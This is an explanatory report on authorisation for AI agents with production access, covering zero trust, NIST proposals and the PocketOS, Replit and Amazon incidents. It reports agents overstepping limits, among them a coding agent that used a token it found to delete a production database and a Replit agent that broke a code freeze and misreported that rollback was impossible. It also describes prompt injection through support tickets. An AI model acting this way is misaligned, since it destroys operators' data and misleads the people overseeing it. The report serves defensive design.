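# Authorisation and access control for AI agents with production system permissions

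## How production access works and what an AI agent changes

Access control determines which people and programs may do what to which computer systems. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and makes calls to tools or other systems until it judges a task done. Companies have begun to connect such agents to production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. For a shop, production includes the database that holds today's orders. Staging is a separate copy used for testing, which might hold invented orders. An agent with production access can restart servers, alter databases and release new code.

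It does all this through APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of requests that systems accept from other programs. A program that sends a delete request to a cloud provider's API gets the same result as a person who clicks "delete" on the provider's website.

### One call, from credential to effect

Suppose an online shop rents its order database from a cloud provider. The provider stores snapshots, which are copies of the database at a given moment, and charges for the space. Someone at the shop decides to delete a two-year-old snapshot.

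The caller's program writes a short message containing the action (delete), the resource (the snapshot's identifier) and a credential. The credential is very often a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. The message travels over an encrypted connection to the provider's gateway, the server that receives API requests. On an ordinary encrypted connection, only the provider proves its identity with a certificate. Under mutual TLS (mTLS), the client must do so too, so the shop's billing program has to present its own certificate to the gateway before it can send the message.

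Next, the gateway has to authenticate the request, which means establishing who or what is making it. With a bearer token, the gateway looks up the string, finds that the provider issued it to the shop's maintenance account, and treats the request as coming from that account. But anyone who gets hold of the string can make the same call. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress in the NIST post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that bearer tokens and fixed API keys do not prove identity.

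The next step is authorisation, which determines whether that caller may perform the requested action on the requested resource. For example, the maintenance account may delete snapshots but not the database itself. The token can also have a narrower scope, which is the set of actions and resources for which it is valid, such as deleting snapshots of the order database. Least privilege is the rule of granting only the permissions that the task needs. A program that compiles a weekly sales report should hold a token that can read the sales table but not change it.

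If the request is authorised, the provider's storage system deletes the snapshot. The provider also logs the time, account, action, resource and outcome. The log helps people reconstruct events afterwards but doesn't prevent them, and it can't distinguish between users who authenticate with the same credential. If three engineers and an agent all use the maintenance token, the log records the maintenance account for all four.

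The caller never has to give a reason. If the caller has permission to delete a snapshot, the deletion goes through even if it is the wrong snapshot.

### Where zero trust puts the checks

Engineers debated where to place these checks long before AI agents existed. Organisations traditionally defended the edge of their network and let anyone who had logged in reach a broad range of systems behind it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move from one system to the next. Zero trust requires an explicit decision for access to each resource, wherever the request comes from, so a deletion request from the shop's head office faces the same checks as one from a café.

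*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". It calls whoever or whatever makes a request a "subject". Subjects include applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so the framework applies to AI agents without modification.

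The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. In the shop's case, the gateway is the enforcement point, and the service it consults is the decision point, which determines whether the maintenance account may delete the snapshot. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point to open or shut the connection and by generating any token the session needs. Besides the account's name, the engine can consider the hour of the request, the software versions on the calling machine and departures from the caller's usual behaviour.

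Where a checkpoint sits matters as much as the rules it enforces. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass through one checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then treated as screened. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because an enforcement point cannot apply rules to traffic that has already passed it. If the shop has a single checkpoint at the edge of its network and runs its agent inside, the agent starts in the implicit trust zone. Placing the checkpoint directly in front of the snapshot API would make every deletion pass through it.

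The 2020 text is loose about how often access must be checked, which matters more for agents than it did for people. Its definition refers to decisions per request, but one of its seven tenets grants access per session and allows the caller's evaluation to have happened only "sometime recently". Another tenet requires fresh checks during a session, for example when the caller wants a new resource or modifies one, but leaves the timing to each organisation's policy. The text does include a warning against treating every request after login as equally valid. Still, an organisation could adopt the per-session reading in good faith, and this might do little harm when an engineer types a dozen commands in an hour. An agent could make hundreds of calls in one session, and a check at the start gives the company very little information about the later ones.

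### Three callers: an engineer, a script and an agent

The same deletion request could come from three quite different callers, and the gateway might receive an identical message from each.

An engineer looks through the list of snapshots, picks one and types the command. Nobody can predict exactly what she will type. Companies accept this because she works at human speed, usually knows why the order database matters to the business, and is accountable for the result.

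Suppose a script runs every night, lists a database's snapshots and deletes those older than thirty days. A colleague can read its ten lines, see that it makes two kinds of call, and issue a token that permits only those two. The script may contain a bug, and a faulty date comparison could delete every snapshot. But it will never resize the database, because no line in it does so.

An agent told "our storage bill is too high, bring it down" might list the snapshots, read a page of the company's internal documentation about how long to keep them, delete some, and then shut down a server that appears idle. A reviewer who reads the agent's source code won't find this sequence of calls, only a loop that sends text to a model and executes what comes back. The model composes the sequence at run time from the task, the descriptions of its tools and whatever text it reads along the way. Language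 models are also non-deterministic, so repeating the same instruction may lead to different deletions.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains how agents complicate least privilege. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare the permissions it needs, and others can check that declaration against the code. An agent "effectively synthesizes many programs on the fly", so there is no fixed program to check. In the paper's example, a user of GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and track problems, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right permissions are easy to state. The agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of issue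 745, the right permissions change. If the issue depends on another one, a helpful agent would read that one too.

Letting the model work out the new permissions for itself is risky, because its context (the text it takes into account for the next step) now includes comments that other people wrote on the issue, and any of them might be hostile. Wiping the context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem.

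| | Engineer | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the call, and when | The person, at the keyboard | The author, while writing the code | The model, at run time |
| What a reviewer can know beforehand | The person's role and training | Every kind of call the code can make | The tools and permissions on offer, but not their use |
| Effect of text met on the way | May deceive the person | None, unless the code executes it | May change the next call |
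| Least privilege | Follows the job | Follows from the code | Follows the task, and can shift in the middle of it |

The distinction between scripts and agents is not absolute. Programs that load plugins also run instructions their developers never saw, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as the nearest precedent for agents. Web browsers handle the problem reasonably well because they can identify the address each piece of code came from and confine that code to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions. For text in an agent's context, the origin is hard to establish, and confinement is missing or, at best, works most of the time.

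An agent can therefore choose its actions roughly as freely as an engineer and carry them out as fast as a script. Reviewing code beforehand, whether the agent's own or code it has written for others to release, does not determine which calls the agent will make to a live system. But a company can decide in advance which calls the system will allow.

### How companies give agents access now

Many companies define that set loosely. NIST describes four convenient habits, none of them new in security.

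The most obvious problem is credential sharing, where someone gives the agent their own password or token and the agent's actions then appear under that person's name. To prevent this, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A verifiable identity that a company issues to a running program instead of a person is called a workload identity. One example is a certificate that names a storage clean-up agent and expires after an hour.

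An API key that never expires is often the quickest way to get a prototype working, and it tends to stay in use. People leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. If an agent carries a key from tool to tool, the key can leak in more places, and an agent that exists for ten minutes may hold a key that is valid for years. NIST points to existing techniques that bind a token to its rightful holder, so that a stolen copy is useless. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

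Companies have always assigned roles that grant more access than any one job needs. Modern token systems do not by themselves prevent this, because they can express a broad permission as easily as a narrow one. People leave much of the extra access unused, but NIST warns that agents may try several paths to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected, with results such as the deletion of entire datasets or codebases. One answer is just-in-time access, in which the system grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task or a time limit ends. For example, an agent could have the right to delete snapshots only for twenty minutes on the evening of the clean-up.

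Finally, developers run agents on their own machines under their own user accounts. The agent can open whatever the developer can, including files where other programs have saved credentials. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox. The post also cautions against relying on human approval to compensate for these problems, since people who see too many requests begin to click "allow" without reading.

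These habits compound, so separate shortcuts by three people can give an agent access that none of them decided to grant. For example, an agent running under a developer's login can read a configuration file, the file may contain an API key, and the key may be permanent and cover the company's whole cloud account.

There is good evidence that these habits exist, but much less evidence of how common they are. NIST bases its list on public comments and talks with companies and other interested parties, and gives no counts. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST in March that current AI practice frequently violates foundational security principles, but this too was a judgement rather than a measurement. The figures in circulation come from vendors. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a survey by the security company Kiteworks in which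 63% of organisations could not hold agents to a stated purpose and 60% could not quickly stop one that misbehaved. Zuplo advises readers to weigh these as vendor figures, which seems right.

### What NIST's project proposes

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security designs from commercial products, opened a project on the problem in February 2026. Its concept paper is a proposal and a list of questions, with no requirements in it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose to take identity standards that companies already use and demonstrate them on agents inside an enterprise. They name five areas of work:

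- telling agents apart from people
- authorising what agents do
- linking an agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- logging its actions under its own identity
- tracking where its prompts and data came from

Of the three suggested use cases, the one that involves production systems is an agent that develops and deploys software. The initial project does not cover agents from untrusted sources outside the company.

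Booth and colleagues, writing for a standards agency, ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which is the same difficulty that arose with GitLab. They ask separately how to prevent prompt injection and, on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail, how to limit the damage once it has happened.

More than 600 responses came in, and the August post on bad habits drew on them. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page now links to a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the NCCoE still welcomes feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets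 out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for an accountable identity for every agent, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, human involvement when more is at stake, and a record that the agent cannot alter. They also call for a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

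That last principle addresses the unpredictability of agents most directly, because it puts the limit outside the model. Biometric Update reports that NIST concedes current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. The practice guide, which will include tested configurations that engineers could copy, is not yet out.

### Three causes of the same deletion

Suppose the shop's staff discover that its maintenance token was used to delete every snapshot of the order database. The log shows a valid token, a permitted action and a successful result. At least three explanations fit that entry, and they require different defences.

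In one case, the agent made a mistake and no attacker was involved. Its task was to cut storage costs, the model mistook the snapshots for leftovers, and the agent issued the calls to delete them. The caller was who it appeared to be, so stronger authentication would have changed nothing. A narrower scope, a rule against deleting the most recent snapshots, or a requirement that a person confirm the deletion would have helped.

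In another case, the agent was following an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. A customer might write in a support ticket that deleting all snapshots will fix the storage problem, and an agent that reads the ticket might delete them. The customer has no permission to delete anything, but the agent does. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

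Telling the agent in its standing instructions to ignore such text offers little protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Christodorescu and colleagues observe that even a model that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit.

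Rittenhouse and Johnson consider the risk greatest when a single agent has sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The outside channel is the easiest of the three to imagine closing. An egress proxy is a server that all of a program's outgoing connections must pass through, and it can block them. A proxy that permits only the cloud provider's address would keep the agent from sending customer records to a stranger's website. It would not prevent the agent from deleting the snapshots, because the deletion request goes to the permitted address.

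Someone may instead have found the token in a log file and called the API from their own machine, without involving the agent. A more careful model or a proxy around the agent would not help against this use of a stolen credential. Binding the token to its rightful holder would, because the thief has the token but cannot supply the proof that must accompany it. Binding does not help against the injected support ticket, because the rightful holder makes that call.

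Investigators may not be able to tell from logs alone which of these happened. In joint guidance on agents in May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies wrote that when an over-privileged agent acts as a confused deputy under a trusted identity, the resulting audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted by Zuplo).

The causes can also overlap. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, keys that someone left behind and forgot, and use them to gain more access. The agent may only be trying to finish its task, with no attacker involved. But the key's owner never meant the agent to have it, so a check that tied the key to its intended holder would have refused the call.

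## How an over-powerful token deleted PocketOS's database

In April 2026, a coding agent used a key that nobody had meant it to have and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company. PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

Most of the story comes from PocketOS and Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. Press reports mostly retell Crane's post, and they disagree about the date. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives 24 April, while *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production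 Database* (2026), a news report in the same database, gives "Friday, April 25". Crane describes a Friday afternoon and 25 April was a Saturday, so 24 April is almost certainly right.

### From a staging task to one API call

The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch, about which he gives no detail. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (on Railway, the virtual disk where a database keeps its files) instead of stopping to report it.

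The agent needed a credential to do that, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of PocketOS's services) with Railway's command-line tool.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the next step and print the same command. It sent one request to Railway's GraphQL API (GraphQL is a request format in which the message itself names the operation). The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of one volume. It did not state whether the volume belonged to staging or production, and the API did not require it to. The token was valid and its owner had the right to delete the volume, so Railway's system deleted it. Crane says this took nine seconds, too short a time for anyone to notice and step in.

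Abdelwahab confirms that the volume was in production, that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. He adds that the API handled the request the same way it would have handled one from a release script.

Neither man explains how an agent working in staging came to use the identifier of a production volume. When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the actual cause. The agent's deletion request is much better evidence, and it is enough to show what Railway's API allowed.

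### The backups and the recovery

Crane then discovered that the backups were gone too. Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so one deletion removed both. By February 2026, Railway's documentation included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer posting as tlonny had raised the same worry on Railway's forum months before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

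Crane restored it. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post does not support that figure. He wrote that more than 30 hours had passed without Railway telling him whether it could recover the data, and that by then his customers were working again with large gaps in their records.

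PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive had just told him the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but this appears to describe the situation before 27 April.

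How Railway restored the data is less clear. Abdelwahab mentions offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for every customer in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but he does not say which copy Railway used. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, its release note for that week, states that deletion through the API had offered "no recovery path". Both accounts can be true if Railway's staff could recover a deleted volume but customers could not. PocketOS got its data back from a copy that it could not restore itself and had not known it could count on.

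### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree most sharply about the token. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had an administrator's unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had four levels of access and that this token had the broadest.

On Railway, a workspace is a team's shared area. It contains projects, and each project has environments such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* describes the same four levels. The support thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, started by brezzy1337, shows which of these levels restrict operations.

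| Credential | What it reaches | Does it restrict operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | No, beyond the owner's own role |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None documented |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None documented |
| OAuth token, for outside apps acting for a user | What the user approves | Yes. Deleting a service needs an admin permission |

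Crane was wrong about environments, because a project token for staging could not have touched a production volume. But he was right about operations, which mattered more for managing domains. If the domains he managed belonged to production, the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production, and nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a token could change domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed" is therefore only partly true. PocketOS could have confined the token to one environment of one project but, as far as the documentation shows, could not have created an ordinary token limited to managing domains.

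The support thread makes Railway look worse, because it shows that Railway had already built a check that could refuse a deletion but did not apply it to the kind of token in PocketOS's file. The user in the thread had a token that could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that it must be an OAuth token without the necessary permission, and that ordinary personal tokens "bypass that check entirely".

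A forum answer in mariocodesforfun's *API Token Read Only Access* explains that a token inherits its owner's role. As a clumsy workaround, a company could invite an extra user with a weaker role and create the token from that account, but few people would think of doing this to manage web addresses.

The evidence supports dividing the blame between Railway and PocketOS. Railway designed a token that could not be limited to one kind of operation and an API that deleted volumes immediately. PocketOS left a long-lived credential where an agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. If Crane's account were entirely right, the fault would lie with PocketOS's suppliers, and PocketOS could hardly have done better. Abdelwahab puts some of the blame on PocketOS for creating a token with more power than the work needed, though he concedes that Railway's token page "didn't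 make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route led to the broadest token. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known its power, which is believable, but not knowing what the token could do was a reason to keep it away from an agent.

By Crane's account, PocketOS gave the agent a task in staging, and the agent reached production with a key it found along the way. Some outside critics assumed the company had given the agent more authority than that. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collected comments from security vendors, including a question from John Gallagher of Viakoo that presumed PocketOS had put an agent in charge of a production database.

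### Instructions and permissions

Crane writes that PocketOS's project settings contained explicit safety rules, and he quotes Cursor's documentation on "destructive guardrails" that can stop calls which would damage production. In its explanation, the agent cited a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, though a sensible reading would have. The choice between these readings was left to the model's judgement, even though the rule existed because people did not fully trust that judgement.

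If a token lacks permission to delete volumes, the API rejects the deletion request however the model interprets its instructions. Crane himself concludes that system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) are "advisory, not enforcing".

A similar case from July 2025 shows the difference between the two more clearly. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the agent from Replit, a service that writes and hosts software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live system, and had told the agent so in writing. The agent ran commands against the live database anyway and deleted records of more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

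Engineering teams often enforce a code freeze by setting their release system to reject changes. Lemkin's freeze existed only in the conversation, so the agent's connection could still write to the database. To enforce the freeze, somebody would have had to replace that connection with a read-only one or move the agent to a copy of the data. Replit chose the second approach after the incident, when its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

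The Replit agent used access it had for its work, while the PocketOS agent used a credential it had found. Written rules did not stop either agent. Such rules may well make dangerous calls rarer, and there is little reason to omit them, but they cannot replace permissions.

### What 48-hour soft deletion covers

Railway's quickest change was to volume deletion, not to tokens. Volumes deleted in its dashboard were already recoverable for 48 hours, but the API call `volumeDelete` removed them immediately. Railway gave the API call the same grace period, according to a reply to sungkhum written in Railway's name in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Under this approach, called soft deletion, the system marks the volume as deleted and hides it, but keeps the data until the period ends. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

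With soft deletion, Crane would have had almost the whole 48-hour grace period to undo the deletion, because he was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS's customers would have lost some minutes of service but no bookings. Soft deletion also protects against any caller, whether an agent, a faulty script, a tired engineer or a thief, as long as the caller cannot end the grace period early.

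The 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the grace period ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. It also covers only some ways of destroying data. On 7 May 2026, less than two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, a customer asked for help after accidentally replacing a production database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). A reply on the forum said that the grace period applied to deleted volumes, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume. Wiping empties a volume without deleting it, but the business loses its data either way.

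Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database, still warned in October 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. It recommends three layers of protection:

- scheduled snapshots of the volume
- point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks
- exported copies that the customer makes and keeps elsewhere

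According to the guide, only the exported copies survive if the volume or the whole project is deleted. It suggests a nightly job that sends them either to a separate storage area on Railway or to another provider. Using another provider is safer for a company worried about agents. An account token can do anything its owner can do on Railway, so the credential that destroyed the original may also be able to reach a copy elsewhere on the same account.

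### The fixed list of tools

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's remote MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools. The agent picks from a list of tools that the server offers, and the server makes the API requests, so the agent does not write its own. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) had announced the server on 17 April, a week before the incident.

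Abdelwahab names several advantages. The user signs in through a browser, so no token needs to be stored in a file. The tokens expire quickly, and the user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. He adds that the tools are predefined, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

Anthropic's *Railway*, a directory entry for connecting Claude to Railway's server, listed sixteen tools in September 2026, none of which deletes a volume. An agent that could reach Railway only through those tools could not have sent the deletion request that PocketOS's agent sent.

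But Railway can add to the server's list of tools. At the end of November 2026, its documentation listed no database tools for the server. By 4 December it listed a group of them, including tools that delete a backup, restore a database to an earlier time and reset its password. A company that approved the server in November would have approved a narrower set of tools than its agent could use a week later.

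One of the tools is also very broad, because it passes requests in ordinary language to Railway's own agent. Railway's *Changelog #0287* (2026) introduced this agent on the day of the PocketOS deletion and described it as having "the same primitives you do". Abdelwahab writes that the agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. If so, the protection comes from that review, and the fixed list adds little.

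Even a reviewed and limited set of operations can fail, as an incident in July 2026 shows. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a customer posting as denseflux (2026) describes asking Railway's agent to set up LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, alongside an existing production application. The agent correctly created a new database for LiteLLM, but then entered the production database's address in LiteLLM's settings, and LiteLLM overwrote the production data. This is one customer's account, but Railway's support bot did not dispute it.

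The task required creating a database and filling in a setting, so no list of permitted tools would have excluded either action, and software that searches for the word "delete" would not have flagged them as destructive. The operation was allowed, but its target was wrong. Soft deletion did not help either, because nothing had deleted a volume. The customer's plan did not include backups, and the bot refused to restore the data because Railway does not do so after "user-initiated actions", which it said included actions by Railway's own agent. Customers evidently cannot rely on the kind of rescue that PocketOS received.

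The server's safeguards also depend on how a company connects to it. Developers can choose individual projects when they connect through OAuth, but the default connection, according to Railway's documentation, reuses the developer's existing login. Project tokens, Railway's narrowest kind, do not work with the server because Railway wants a user's identity for billing and audit records. The server only labels destructive tools, and whether a person is asked to confirm their use depends on the program the agent runs in.

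An agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can also bypass the server. If it finds an account token in a file, it can call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did. A firewall that let the agent reach Railway at all would probably have allowed that call too. Railway's documentation is more cautious than Abdelwahab and advises customers to limit the server to "non-critical environments where possible".

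### Token scoping since the incident

Abdelwahab promised to review how the token page presents its choices. The choices had not changed by late November 2026. Railway's documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens, which differ in how much they can access, and OAuth as the only option that lets users grant permissions individually.

In August 2026, four months after the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as dimau asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token, so that an agent could look at production without being able to change it (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that the customer could use the MCP server with custom instructions requiring the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. The customer would therefore still be relying partly on a written rule to protect production.

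Railway did add one new limit that month, access groups for large customers, which let an administrator decide which people see which projects (Railway, *Changelog #0303*, 2026). The limit applies to whatever a person signs in to, including the API, the MCP server and the tools of Railway's agent, so it also applies to an agent working under that person's login. It does not apply to workspace tokens. According to Railway's *Access groups*, these tokens represent the workspace rather than a person, so they belong to no group and reach every project. The page tells customers to treat them as equivalent to administrator access.

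At the end of 2026, a small company that needed a token for its production domains could therefore limit it to the production environment, much as it could have in April. But it still had no documented way to create an ordinary token that could manage domains without also being able to delete the database.

### Permission, size of damage and reversibility

Railway's changes and Crane's demands act at different points. A limit on permission makes the system refuse an operation. A limit on the size of the damage reduces what a harmful operation can reach if it succeeds. Reversibility lets people undo the operation after it has succeeded.

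| Incident | Limit on permission | Limit on damage | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token valid only for domain changes | A token confined to staging, or backups stored apart from the volume | Soft deletion, which the API then lacked |
| Replit, July 2025 | A read-only connection during the freeze | A separate database for development | A rollback, which worked |
| denseflux, July 2026 | Little, since the task required the operations | A project that did not contain the production database | A backup, which the customer's plan did not include |

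Of the three, only a limit on permission prevents the harm outright, but somebody has to know in advance what the task will need. That was easy for Crane's domain token and would have been hard for the LiteLLM job. Limiting damage takes less foresight, because an operator can keep the production database out of a project without predicting what an agent will do there. This is less convenient, because an agent without access to production can't repair it.

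Reversibility requires the least foresight, and Abdelwahab makes it central to Railway's approach, in which "every action is undo-able". That claim is too strong even for Railway, where wiping a volume cannot be undone. Reversibility also applies only to stored data. An agent that sends customer records to a stranger cannot recall them, and restoring a database does not undo the effects of the outage. PocketOS recovered its bookings on the Monday, two days after customers came to collect the cars they had booked.

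## How Amazon's outages tested permissions and code review

PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in a file to delete a database. Four months earlier, according to the Financial Times, an agent at Amazon took down part of a live service with permissions it got from the engineer using it. Amazon blames the permissions, not the agent. It responded by requiring more peer review, which software companies have long used to catch mistakes.

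### The Cost Explorer disruption

A 13-hour interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. They said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the service runs on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's February 2026 account.

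By this account, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the change without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. (A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) Amazon stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

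Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied the central claim that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out. Quinn (2026) goes further in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describing a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's service for building cloud resources from a written template. Quinn is a long-standing commentator on AWS but gives no source for this detail.

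The dispute is sharper over a second outage, which Amazon employees linked to Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which division had the outage, not whether one occurred.

Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped the deletion, whoever requested it. But "any developer tool" could have caused the outage only in the sense that any tool with the same role would have had permission to. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without deleting a live environment, because she knows what the environment is for. An agent choosing between several fixes may well try one she would have ruled out. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it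 published no figures. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but users can turn this protection off.

The safeguards Amazon added include "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague approves the role, or each change someone makes with it. A colleague who checked only the role might have noticed that it was too broad, but would not have seen the decision to delete.

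### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. In the longest, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, and Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment".

The Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing for a meeting on 10 March. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and credits this detail to the Financial Times. In a later article, Fortune (2026) credits it to CNBC.

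Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, had written to staff about the meeting. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's report of the remedy that drew the most attention: junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

In its second public correction in three weeks, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

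Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten review in some form. CNBC saw a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The denial could still be accurate, because the reset applied to all changes to those systems rather than specifically to those made with AI tools. It is not publicly known whether Treadwell's sign-off rule took effect.

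The wiki incident would have been hard to catch under either rule. There was no AI-written code for a senior engineer to read. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary change by a colleague, and would have had reason to object only if they knew that the wiki page behind it was out of date.

### What code review assumes

In code review, a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the running software. Programmers usually submit the change as a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines they want to add and remove. Reading it can establish what will happen in production only if the reviewer sees the actual script, program or command that will run and can infer its effects by reading it. The code or command also has to stay the same between the review and the run.

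Human-written programs only approximate this, though the ten-line script that deletes old snapshots comes close. How close an agent comes depends on what the company reviews.

| | Code an agent writes | The agent's own program | API calls it issues live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer see what will run? | Yes | Only the loop, instructions and tools | No, because the calls do not exist yet |
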